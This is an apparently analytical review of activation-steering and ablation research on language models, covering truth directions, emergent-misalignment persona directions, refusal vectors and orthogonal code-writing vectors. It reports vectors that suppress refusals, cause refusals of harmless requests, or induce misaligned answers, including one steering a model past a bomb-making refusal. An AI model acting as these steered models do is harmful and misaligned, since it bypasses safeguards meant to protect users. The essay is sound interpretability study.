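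The main weakness is that the team found the deleted direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as much as possible. Most steering vectors are differences in means, which had much less effect in the patching tests. On Pythia-1.4B, patching along the trained direction reversed 53.5 per cent of the treebank predictions, compared with 17.4 per cent for the difference in means and 0.6 per cent for a random direction. Deleting an ordinary steering vector for sentiment might therefore do less damage.

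### Truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, added and subtracted a truth direction but did not delete it. They computed the direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on true and false statements about cities, including negated ones, at the punctuation that ends each statement. They applied it to statements about the meanings of Spanish words, followed by "This statement is:". In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, adding the vector to false statements moved the model 85 per cent of the way to the answers it gave for true ones. Subtracting it from true statements moved the model 97 per cent of the way in the other direction. *MURANO* (2026) reproduces these results, with figures of 88 and 98 per cent.

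The city statements had no "TRUE" or "FALSE" after them, so the vector can't simply have come from those answers. But Marks and Tegmark also built a vector from likely and unlikely continuations of text that stated no facts. That vector moved the model 70 and 54 per cent of the way. In the Spanish statements, truth and likelihood were almost perfectly correlated, so a vector for plausible text could have much of the same effect as a vector for truth.

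Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, deleted truth directions. They asked five Qwen and Gemma models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements. For true statements, deleting a single direction at every layer and position changed 98.6 to 100 per cent of the correct "Yes" answers to "No".

This result is weaker evidence than it looks that the models rely on the direction to judge truth, because the team trained the direction to produce it. Training rewarded directions that produced "Yes" when added to the activations for false statements and "No" when deleted from those for true ones, with a penalty for disturbing unrelated text. The team also blocked every other answer. A direction that favours the word "Yes" would meet these conditions. A model that had only lost its information about truth would have to guess, so a switch rate near 100 per cent suggests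 either that it defaults to "No" without that information or that zeroing the component pushes it towards "No". Mean ablation, which replaces the component with its average instead of zero, would help to separate these explanations. Asking the models to answer "No" to true statements would show whether the deletion changes their judgement or only makes the word "No" more likely.

Yu and colleagues also found sets of up to five mutually orthogonal directions and tested random mixtures of each set. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, deleting any one of the tested mixtures from the largest set switched every answer. In the smallest Gemma, deleting a mixture switched 27 per cent of answers on average. The Qwen result is hard to explain if the five directions hold redundant copies of the same information, because deleting one mixture leaves four dimensions untouched. The model's answer may instead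 depend on a total across all five directions, which falls below some threshold when any large part of it is removed.

### Deleting a direction before the model learns to use it

Researchers can also take a direction from one model and delete it from another. Nadaf (2026) did this for emergent misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens the model's existing representation of a reckless character.

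Nadaf looked for this representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The response's wording was identical both times, so it could not explain the difference in activations. That difference could still include different predictions about the next word, since a reckless speaker is likely to continue differently. Nadaf used many such differences to extract a small group of directions that were similar across four unrelated subjects.

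Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7 per cent of answers to unrelated questions misaligned, as judged by another language model. When Nadaf deleted the directions from the activations throughout the fine-tuning, the figure was 0. Deleting the same number of random directions instead gave 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model, without this fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

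These results from deletion during training show that the directions matter for acquiring the behaviour, but not how much a finished model depends on them. When Nadaf deleted the directions only while an already fine-tuned model wrote its answers, misalignment fell by 36 per cent (confidence interval 17 to 52). The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, or deletion may just be less effective at this stage.

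The deletion was also less selective than it first appears. The fine-tuned model gave the bad advice it had been trained on about 90 per cent of the time, but never did so when the direction was deleted during training. Nadaf scored this advice and the answers to unrelated questions on the same alignment scale, so the two results are not independent. Still, the deletion may have removed the ability to play any bad character, or the general tendency to give bad advice, rather than something specific to misbehaviour on unrelated questions. The random directions may also have made up a much smaller share of the activations than the deleted direction, and Nadaf did not run a control matched for this. The misaligned answers covered many subjects, so a short list of favoured words is unlikely to explain them, though a broad preference for reckless phrasing could.

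Nadaf contrasts deletion with an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, who subtracted a persona direction during fine-tuning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent, although they ran each condition only once. They suggest that subtraction pushed the component along that direction below zero and that training then compensated. Deletion holds the component at a fixed value, so training has no such push to compensate for.

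### When the behaviour survives

If deletion changes nothing, the model may not use the direction, or it may have another way to get the same information. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive when either of two components is above 1, and both are 2 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones. Deleting either component alone has no effect, although the model uses both. Its reliance on them shows only when both are deleted and it classifies every review as negative.

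Deleting a single truth direction may leave enough information about truth for the model to answer correctly. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that truth takes up two dimensions, because probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) builds on this work, and its measurements suggest that a single direction captures less of the available information about truth when the model has learned fewer of the facts.

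Deletion may also fail to remove its target. Nadaf edited the model's weights after fine-tuning so they could no longer write along the persona directions. A new search found about 97 per cent of the persona representation back inside the space the edit was meant to clear, and the bad behaviour returned at the same steering strength as in the unedited model. Checking the activations after a deletion is therefore as important as checking the output.

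Even a successful deletion can understate how much a direction contributes, because other parts of the model may have been counteracting it. In four models that judged statements true or false, Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of each model's preference for the right answer. They then changed the signal from these neurons in steps and measured the contribution of 81 later neurons and weight directions, of which 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. One neuron in Gemma lowered the preference for the right answer by 2.1 when the signal was intact and raised it by 3.9 when the signal was fully reversed.

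Ahmad and colleagues found that, within the normal range of activations, the later neurons' contributions changed roughly linearly with the strength of the signal, with no threshold at which they switched on. These neurons were already opposing the signal, and weakening it reduced their opposition, which can look as if the model is detecting and repairing damage. If a steering direction is opposed in a similar way, the loss after deletion will be smaller than the direction's own contribution.

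### Can deletion open a new pathway?

An effect after deletion can be misleading too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching along a direction can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

hidden state = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

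Only the third unit affects the output. The first stores x but has no connection to the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so the team calls it dormant.

If a researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, the hidden state goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5. This makes the direction seem to carry the input, but the patch only turns the difference in the first unit into activity in the second.

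Directional ablation has the same problem. With an input of 5, deleting the direction turns (5, 0, 5) into (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output is 2 × (−2.5) + 5 = 0. The output is also 0 for every other input, so the deletion seems to have removed the network's only record of x. Yet zeroing the first unit, the second unit, or both doesn't change the output. Mean ablation doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the output equal to the average input every time.

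Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using GPT-2 Small and unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They trained two directions to carry the order of the names, one in the hidden units of an MLP and one in the residual stream. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its hidden space can't affect the output. They removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched along what was left. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the average preference reversed.

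| Location in layer 8 | Trained direction (%) | Without its disconnected part (%) | Entire activation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden units | 46.7 | 13.5 | −8 |
| Residual stream | 140.7 | 127.5 | 123.6 |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The team could even find such a direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. (All of the residual stream affects some later part of the model, so here "disconnected" means disconnected from three attention heads known to pick the name.)

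Makelov and colleagues raised the same concern about an operation close to zero ablation. In GPT-2-XL, removing an activation's component along a specially chosen direction, without scaling that direction to length 1, could make the model state a false fact. The effect almost disappeared when they used the direction without its disconnected part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects sound explanations. In the three-unit network, patching the third unit from 5 into 1 correctly changes the output to 5. But that unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output because −0.4 × 2 + 0.8 = 0. Patching with only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8, so the test rejects the third unit even though it alone produces the network's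 output.

This objection holds for the small network. The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so the test favours it over the sound one. Rescaling what remains to length 1 doesn't help, because both directions then give 5. The network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part always leaves the same line, (0, 2, 1). A real MLP writes to hundreds of dimensions, so what remains can differ between directions. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction in their small network is artificial, since rotating its hidden space turns the misleading direction into the sound one.

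The two teams also disagree about the GPT-2 results. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. They note that a tiny shift in two nearly equal probabilities, from 0.505 to 0.5025, would count as a reduction of about 50 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so a consistent shift from one of them matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual recall that fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, since such a direction may only return the answer from its training pair.

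More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues don't accept that these effects are illusions. They argue that normal activations vary in directions that later parts of the model ignore, so a faithful representation will usually include some of that variation. This is a reasonable defence of the directions as descriptions of the network, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the pathway that a patch or deletion switches on, which is what matters for the claim that steering vectors capture concepts.

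Both teams found a direction in the residual stream that changed the predicted name in at least 70 per cent of cases, and this agreement is the most important point for steering vectors. Everything the earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through the residual stream, so the model has fewer ways to carry the information without using the direction. Researchers are more likely to find a dormant pathway when they train a direction to change the output, because training can find one as easily as a pathway the model normally uses. Tigges and colleagues acknowledged this risk for their sentiment direction, and it also applies to the truth directions of Yu and colleagues. A difference in means isn't chosen for its effect on the output, so deleting one at the commas would be a useful check on the sentiment result.

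## How does a vector added in the middle layers change the text?

A vector added to the residual stream becomes part of the input to every later component. The stream carries it directly to the unembedding matrix, where it adds the fixed word scores that the logit lens shows. The vector also enters each later MLP, which may respond differently depending on what else is in the stream. It can also change which positions an attention head reads from and what the head copies from those positions.

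An attention head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The product of one position's query with another's key gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights for summing the values. A fourth matrix, W_O, converts the sum into a vector that the head adds to the stream. Researchers call the query and key matrices the QK circuit, which determines which positions the head reads from. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions.

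### The same vector at every position

Suppose the researcher adds s at every position. If one ignores normalisation and the encoding of word order, the score between positions i and j becomes

(h_i + s)M(h_j + s)ᵀ = h_iMh_jᵀ + h_iMsᵀ + sMh_jᵀ + sMsᵀ

where M = W_QW_Kᵀ. The second and fourth terms are the same for every j, and softmax ignores anything that raises all the scores equally. Only the third term, sMh_jᵀ, can directly change where position i reads from. *DISCO* (2025) proves a matching result for vectors added inside a head: adding one vector to every key leaves attention unchanged, while adding one to the queries shifts it.

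The effect on copying doesn't cancel. As with the penultimate-layer vector for mathematics, the head passes on a transformed copy of s wherever it reads from. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, call this copy the steering value vector:

svv(s) = (s ⊙ γ)W_VW_O

Here γ is the vector of learned weights in the normalisation before the head, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The rest of the normalisation scales the copy by a factor that varies between prompts, without changing its direction.

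### Tracing a refusal vector

Cheng and colleagues traced a refusal vector through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The vector is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at a layer near the middle. Adding it at every position makes the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes them refuse less.

Activation patching usually compares two prompts and a single next token. Here the prompt was the same in both runs and only one run had the vector. The team let the steered model write an answer, then had the model read that answer with and without the vector. Wherever the two runs favoured different next tokens, they recorded the difference between the two tokens' logits. They then asked how far each connection, from one component's output to a later component's input, moved this difference towards the steered choice when it alone carried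 its steered activation. Qwen has 195,865 such connections, too many to test one by one, so they used an estimate:

importance ≈ (u_steered − u_unsteered) · g

where u is what the earlier component sends. The gradient g measures how strongly the logit difference responds to small changes in the later component's input, averaged over ten steering strengths. The team averaged the importance over all these positions and answers, and repeated the procedure on answers written without steering.

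To check the estimates, the researchers steered the models while holding all but the most important connections at their unsteered values. About 10 per cent of the connections (900 of 8,790 in Gemma) recovered 85 per cent of the effect on the logit difference, and the rest recovered almost none of it.

In Gemma, the two runs favoured different tokens at 40,473 of 153,896 positions, or more than 100 per answer. Both runs received the same text, so earlier words can't explain the differences. The refusal vector therefore keeps changing the model's choices well past the first word, unlike the last-layer vector, which mainly promoted "To". The count doesn't measure how much the later changes matter.

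The team then blocked one route at a time while the models generated text. To block the QK route, at each step they ran the model without the vector, stored its attention weights, and used those weights in the steered run. The table shows how much of the steering effect each block removed. The model columns cover only runs that added the vector on harmless requests.

| Blocked route | Gemma (%) | Llama (%) | Qwen (%) | Average over adding and subtracting (%) |
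|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (QK) | 3 | 11 | 5 | 8.83 |
| All changes to the values (OV) | 57 | 96 | 47 | 64 |
| Steering value vectors only | 35 | 86 | 17 | 47 |
| The vector's direct input to the MLPs | 29 | 50 | 60 | 45 |

The refusal vector evidently works mostly by changing what heads copy and how MLPs respond. The MLPs may matter as much as attention. In Qwen, blocking the MLPs' direct input did far more damage than removing the steering value vectors, and in all three models about half of the most important connections led into MLPs. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also reports that some concepts added to a Gemma model affected MLP features in the next layer. Cheng and colleagues did not examine what the MLPs do with the vector, although MLPs are the components whose response is most likely to depend on context.

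The low figure for attention weights measures only the vector's direct influence on where heads attend, since freezing the weights removes nothing else. The stored weights came from a model that had read the steered text so far, so heads could still respond to a refusal that had already begun. The experiments with "Okay" and "To" showed that attention to an earlier word can shape the rest of an answer.

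The importance of the QK circuit also depends on where the vector enters. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studied vectors added only to queries, which can act only by moving attention. Removing the parts of these vectors that moved attention the most eliminated most of the steering. But the same shifts also damaged reasoning and retrieval, by drawing attention away from the few tokens the models relied on (in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80 per cent of the attention). Blocking only shifts from these tokens to the rest preserved more than 95 per cent of the steering effect and reduced the damage five- to sevenfold. Moving attention can therefore steer a model, although the refusal vector's effect hardly depends on it.

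### Different vectors, the same connections

Cheng and colleagues trained two more refusal vectors for Gemma and Llama, at the same layers as before. One made the wording of suitable example answers more likely, and the other favoured those answers over contrasting ones. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet the connections most important to each vector's effect overlapped by roughly 90 per cent or more, and the connections found for one vector recovered most of the effect of another. Random sets of connections twice as large recovered less than 10 per cent.

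However, random connections are a weak comparison. Testing a vector for another behaviour would show whether these connections are specific to refusal or would carry any strong signal from that layer. The three vectors are also not fully independent, because the team used the first to generate some of the training text for the other two. A shared circuit therefore doesn't show that any of them is the model's own direction for refusal.

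Most of each vector's entries were unnecessary. Researchers ranked the entries by how strongly the output responded to a small change in each, then set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. The vectors kept most of their effect after losing about 85 per cent of their entries in Gemma, 88 per cent in Qwen and 96 per cent in Llama. With 84 per cent removed, the difference-in-means vector still made Gemma refuse 99.5 per cent of harmless requests. Removing entries at random worked only up to about 40 per cent.

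The remaining entries overlapped between methods more than chance would predict. But single entries of the residual stream correspond to neither words nor concepts, so the overlap doesn't support either reading. Dropping entries also made Gemma worse at predicting general text. Its perplexity was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the full vector and 20.1 with the reduced one.

### Words that appear after the OV circuit

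The most direct evidence on whether steering vectors capture concepts or only shift word preferences comes from applying the logit lens to the steering value vectors. As the limits of out-projection showed, later layers can raise the score of a word that the vector itself doesn't promote, and a head's OV circuit is one place where this can happen. *VISIT* (2023) found that attention values align with the vocabulary only after W_O has transformed them, which is a reason to decode after that step.

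In Gemma, the refusal vector trained on example answers decoded to "disambiguazione", "httphttps" and "Lähteet" (Finnish for "sources"). After the vector passed through the OV circuit of one head at layer 16, its top tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". A head at layer 22 gave "integrity" and "honesty". Llama's difference-in-means vector was also unreadable until it had passed through the heads. One important head in Gemma opposed the steering, and its copy of the vector decoded to words about harm only with the sign reversed. Torop and colleagues found similar inverted heads.

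Cheng and colleagues chose the words in their figures by hand from each head's top 20, but they also published the full lists. For the layer-16 head, at least 13 of the 20 tokens concern forbidding or preventing something, so hand-picking can't explain that result. The evidence from a head at layer 17 is much less convincing. The figure shows "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant", but the full list also includes the Spanish word for "city" twice and a piece of computer code. Passing random vectors through the same heads would be a useful control, since some OV circuits may produce words about prohibition from many different inputs.

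An unreadable logit-lens list is therefore poor evidence that a vector doesn't work through words. The function vectors that decoded to fragments in Nadaf's experiments may also become readable a few layers later.

### A concept or a delayed push?

The steering value vectors are consistent with the view that steering only shifts word preferences, if the shift happens in later layers. Each one points in the same direction whatever the prompt, so a head that passes it on promotes the same words every time. The way the team chose and tested the difference-in-means vector also favoured vectors that promote certain words. They selected it partly by how much it changed the probability of tokens that begin a refusal, such as "I". On harmless requests, they counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a vector that only promoted those phrases would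 have passed the test.

However, most of the words that appear after the heads, such as "prohibition" and "malignant", are ones a model seldom writes when it declines a request. Later components would have to turn this theme into "I cannot", and the loss from blocking the MLPs suggests that they do so in part. Of the heads listed for the Gemma vector trained on example answers, only one, at layer 23, favoured tokens close to a refusal's wording, such as "wouldn" and "don". The evidence suggests that the vector first strengthens ideas related to refusal and then, through later layers, the words that express them. Projecting the output directions of refusal phrases out of the heads' copies would test this.

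Other vectors show a similar mixture. Yang, Cho and colleagues (*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, 2025) trained vectors to make Llama-3.1-8B perform tasks without examples. These vectors also acted mainly through OV circuits. The later layers transformed them almost linearly, rotating vectors from early layers towards words relevant to the task and mostly lengthening or shortening vectors from late ones. If one fixed linear transformation described this process for every prompt, even an early vector would amount to a fixed list of word scores. But four of the seven main tasks were classification tasks with only a few possible labels, where promoting the labels would help a great deal.

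The effects of the vectors for mathematics depended more on context as they passed through the network. In the Qwen model that Sinii and colleagues studied, the shift at each token became less similar to the average shift over the first several layers, though the cosine similarity stayed above 0.3. It then became more similar again near the output. Context apparently alters the vector's effect along the way, before much of that effect converges on a shared direction.

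The past-tense and Spanish vectors that Shih and colleagues tested clearly don't work by restoring, at one point, a state the model would normally be in. The team took the activation from a prompt with correct examples and copied it into a prompt with shuffled ones. Copying it at the steering layer only had less than 2 per cent of the effect of copying it at every later layer too. The steering vectors also did almost nothing when scaled to the natural difference between the two prompts, but worked at 77 and 26 times that length. Subtracting the vector soon after adding it removed the effect, so the vector had to stay in the stream for later layers to use. The team chose settings where steering was strong, and a natural state could still be spread over several layers or positions.

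Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that does change what a model computes from. They trained a Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then changed the model's internal record of one part of the state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered value 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits of the same kind. When the next move was different, the answer changed to match, which a push towards one token can't explain. A function vector for the first version produced the intended state in 64 per cent of new cases, but only 6 to 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the directions that held the record.

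### Angle, length and lost context

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Suppose the steering vector is s = (1, 0) and the activation is h = (0, 3), where the second entry stands for the context. With a coefficient of 4, the activation becomes (4, 3). Its length rises from 3 to 5, and its cosine similarity to s rises from 0 to 0.8.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated changes in the direction of activations from changes in their length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given activations scaled to length 1 did about as well as those given the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing. The information about these concepts is therefore almost entirely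 in the direction.

The activation's length still affected the quality of the text. The team compared adding a vector with rotating the activation to the same angle without changing its length, which in the example gives (2.4, 1.8) instead of (4, 3). At high strengths, rotation damaged fluency much more than addition did. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, making the rotated activations 20 per cent longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the effect on the target behaviour.

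Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation of fixed length has limited room, so a strong concept leaves less for the context. In the example, rotation shrinks the context entry from 3 to 1.8, while addition leaves it at 3. But these models normalise the activation before each component uses it, so (4, 3) and (2.4, 1.8) are identical by the time the next layer uses them. A longer activation may still help because whatever the later layers add, including their errors, changes it proportionally less. Length doesn't always matter, since restoring the original length after adding an ordinary fixed vector made little difference.

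The same normalisation is why a large coefficient can overwrite the context. At a coefficient of 40, the activation in the example is (40, 3). The context entry is still 3, but after normalisation it has about a thirteenth of its original strength, so later components receive nearly the same input whatever the prompt is. Strong steering can impair the model even before the context is overwritten. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of ability as activations leaving the region that later layers can decode reliably. Luo and colleagues found that stronger query vectors drew more attention away from important tokens.

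At very large coefficients, the vector affects the output mainly through the direct route. The later layers receive normalised inputs, so what they add in response to the vector stays within a fixed limit, while αv keeps growing. This is why, in the proof in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, even a middle-layer vector ends up acting as a fixed list of word scores.

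## Does one vector stand for one concept?

Calling a steering vector "the feature for X" implies that the model has one direction for X, and that the vector carries X and little else. The three refusal vectors cast doubt on the first idea, because they pointed in different directions but worked through much the same connections. Researchers have since tested both ideas more directly.

### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

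Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started from a single vector for Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. The model normally refuses when asked how to build a bomb, but with the vector added at layer 8, it defined a Python class called "Bomb". The vector came from the method in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors*, which needs no examples of the behaviour. The method searches for a fixed-length vector that changes a later layer's activations as much as possible. Random vectors of the same length usually just make the model rephrase its normal answer.

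G-W then trained a second vector to produce the same average change at layer 16 while staying orthogonal to the first, a third orthogonal to both, and so on. The new vectors shrank to nothing after 1,558 rounds. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, including on other prompts. Most of the later ones produced refusals. G-W later estimated that about 800 vectors also worked for each of two other behaviours, answering as an alien species and posing science problems. When Sinii and colleagues trained orthogonal vectors for mathematics, accuracy fell with each new one, so the number of vectors that work may depend on the behaviour.

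The substitutes for the code vector were weaker than the original, needing a length of about 20 to work instead of 7. When G-W shortened some of them to 7, the model refused as usual. G-W suggested two explanations but was not confident in either. The model might store a common concept like coding in many redundant copies, or the extra vectors might be inputs that never arise in ordinary use.

### How many directions can do one job

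Suppose the later layers use only the sum of the first two entries of the state to determine whether the model writes code. The vectors (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) are orthogonal, yet adding either one raises the sum by 2. So does adding (2, 0, 5) or (2, 0, −5), which point in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.72). When the unsteered model writes code, its activations might move only along (1, 1, 0). Steering can't identify that direction, because all four vectors raise the sum by the same amount.

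Geometrically, all 800 vectors could share a small component along a single "code" direction. The squared cosine similarities between a set of orthogonal vectors and any fixed direction add up to at most 1, so if 800 vectors share equally, each has a similarity of at most 0.035. At a length of 20, each vector would then have a component of up to 0.7 along the code direction, and the original vector would need a similarity of only 0.1 to match it. But random directions in a space this large have a typical similarity of 0.022, so about one random vector in 18 would also reach 0.7 at a length of 20. If only that component mattered, a fair number of random vectors of that length should make the model write code. The post reports no such test.

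Averaging experiments give some evidence that the vectors share a direction. When G-W averaged code vectors and restored the length lost in averaging, the averages made the model produce code again. Without that rescaling, the average of the first 20 vectors had no effect. A reader pointed out that averaging n orthogonal vectors divides their length by √n, so an average of eight has a length of only about 7, at which the individual vectors also fail. Rescaled averages worked less well for three other behaviours. For example, averaged vectors for posing science problems sometimes made the model comply with harmful requests instead.

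Another reader argued that the layers in between are nonlinear and can turn unrelated inputs into nearly the same output. In that reader's test, different code vectors led to very similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. G-W had trained the vectors to produce this similarity, so the result confirms that the training worked but does not explain why so many solutions exist.

If hundreds of directions can make a model write code, finding one of them is weak evidence that it is the model's own representation of code. G-W proposed a better test, which is to let the model write code without steering and check which of the directions appear strongly in its activations.

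The large number of vectors doesn't support the token reading either. The same limit on cosine similarities applies to output directions, so 800 orthogonal vectors can't all push strongly and directly towards "class". One reader suggested that each vector might stand for a different token common in code, which the model then plans around. But the vectors seem to work by producing a similar state at layer 16, which could represent programming or just make the words that open a program more likely.

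Different vectors can also have similar effects when nobody deliberately made them different. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusal directions from several datasets. The directions differ geometrically, but adding any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affects the style of the refusals.

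### Different training runs, different vectors

Even repeating the same training can produce a different vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* studies models that infer something their training examples never state. For example, a model learns the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and can then name the hidden city. Other tasks hide a mathematical function behind a codename. In Gemma 3 12B, adding a trained vector only at the codename was enough for the model to identify what the codename stood for.

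An obvious candidate for such a vector is the model's average activation on "London" minus its activation on "City 12345". In early layers, this difference works well too, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to it. For the functions, a trained vector was no closer to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions. When the team trained five vectors for one function, changing only the random seed, they also had low similarity to each other.

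The researchers suggest that training finds a representation that the model already has and uses for other tasks. Something like this is probably true, since the vectors let the model answer questions unlike those in training. But if each training run finds a different vector, no single vector can be that representation. The vectors may share a component that later layers use, as (2, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −5) share a first coordinate of 2, or they may produce the same result in different ways.

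Another of their vectors doesn't seem to stand for a concept. The team trained it to make the model choose risky options when a trigger phrase was present and safe ones otherwise. With the same vector applied in both cases, the model chose correctly on almost all new examples of the same kind. The effect disappeared when the researchers restored the unsteered attention queries at the last token in every layer. The vector apparently makes attention from the last token detect the trigger, so neither "risk" nor "safety" would be an accurate name for it.

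### Splitting a vector into parts

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector carries only one concept. They built difference-in-means vectors for medical text by contrasting answers to biomedical questions with answers to general questions, and for unsafe text by contrasting unsafe answers with safe ones. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at layers halfway and three quarters of the way through each network.

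To split the vectors, they matched each token's activation in the first set with the most similar activation in the second and subtracted. This gave thousands of small steering vectors, and they trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on them. Training on differences, with no offset in the reconstruction, avoids some of the problems Mayne and colleagues had when they fed a steering vector to an ordinary autoencoder. The 16 directions rebuilt the original vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

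The team steered with each direction and asked a language model to describe how the text changed. They kept directions that were relevant, had the described effect and did not duplicate one another. At layer 20 of Qwen, the medical vector yielded directions for cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases. The language model described one direction in Llama as "Frequent use of the word 'patients'". A difference-in-means vector can therefore mix broad topics with something close to a preference for one word.

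To measure purity, the team steered the models on 128 general instructions. For each one, a language model named the most prominent concept that steering had added. Another model converted these descriptions to vectors, and the purity score is the average similarity between them. It is high when a direction adds the same concept whatever the instruction. As a control, the team put randomly chosen differences through the same selection process. The numbers in brackets show how many directions passed.

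| Text and layer | Whole vector | Autoencoder directions | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) |
| Medical, Qwen 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) |
| Medical, Llama 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) |
| Medical, Llama 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) |
| Unsafe, Qwen 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.549 (2) |
| Unsafe, Qwen 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.230 (1) |
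| Unsafe, Llama 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.276 (2) |
| Unsafe, Llama 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | none |

The autoencoder's directions were usually more consistent than the whole vector, except for the unsafe vector at layer 13 of Qwen, which was almost entirely about cyberattacks. Selection explains part of the improvement, since random differences that passed the same selection were also more consistent than the whole vector in five of seven cases. However, only 13 random differences passed, compared with 36 of the autoencoder's directions.

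A high score means that a direction has a narrow effect, but the direction may not represent a concept. A vector that made the model write "patients" in every answer would score very well. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a vector mixes several concepts. The whole medical vector at layer 20 of Qwen often added something medical, but the judge's descriptions also included "two horses" and "moderate Sudoku complexity". Some of that variety may come from text disrupted by the very strong steering, which used vectors 0.6 to 1.2 times as long as a typical activation.

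Language models also wrote the descriptions, checked them and named the concepts for the purity score. Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels for comparison and didn't report how often the judges agreed. A second measure, which depends less on the judges' wording, compares how steering shifts the vector representation of each whole answer. On the medical data, the autoencoder's directions also did better by this measure.

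The number of parts a vector splits into depends on the method. For the unsafe vector at layer 13 of Qwen, autoencoders with 16, 32, 64 and 128 features gave 7, 8, 18 and 33 usable directions. A new random seed produced broadly similar concepts but divided them differently. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, gave similar purity scores but different concepts, so Hiramatsu and colleagues don't claim to have found the one correct decomposition.

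### Can clean examples guarantee a pure vector?

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested whether the examples used to build a vector can predict how well it steers. They divided the squared length of the difference in means by the total variance within the two groups. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the vector steered. They then made artificial activations with a known concept direction and many irrelevant ones. In these, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference in means matched the known direction.

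This ratio can detect noise, but it is not a reliable test of purity because a consistent confound can raise it. The irrelevant directions in the artificial data varied at random, whereas in real examples something else may change every time the concept does. In the example with answer letters, the vector was (0, 2) when the letters cancelled out and (2, 2) when A was always the matching answer. The second vector's squared length is 8 instead of 4, so the ratio doubles if the variance stays the same, but the vector's similarity to the concept falls from 1 to 0.71.

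### Harmfulness or refusal?

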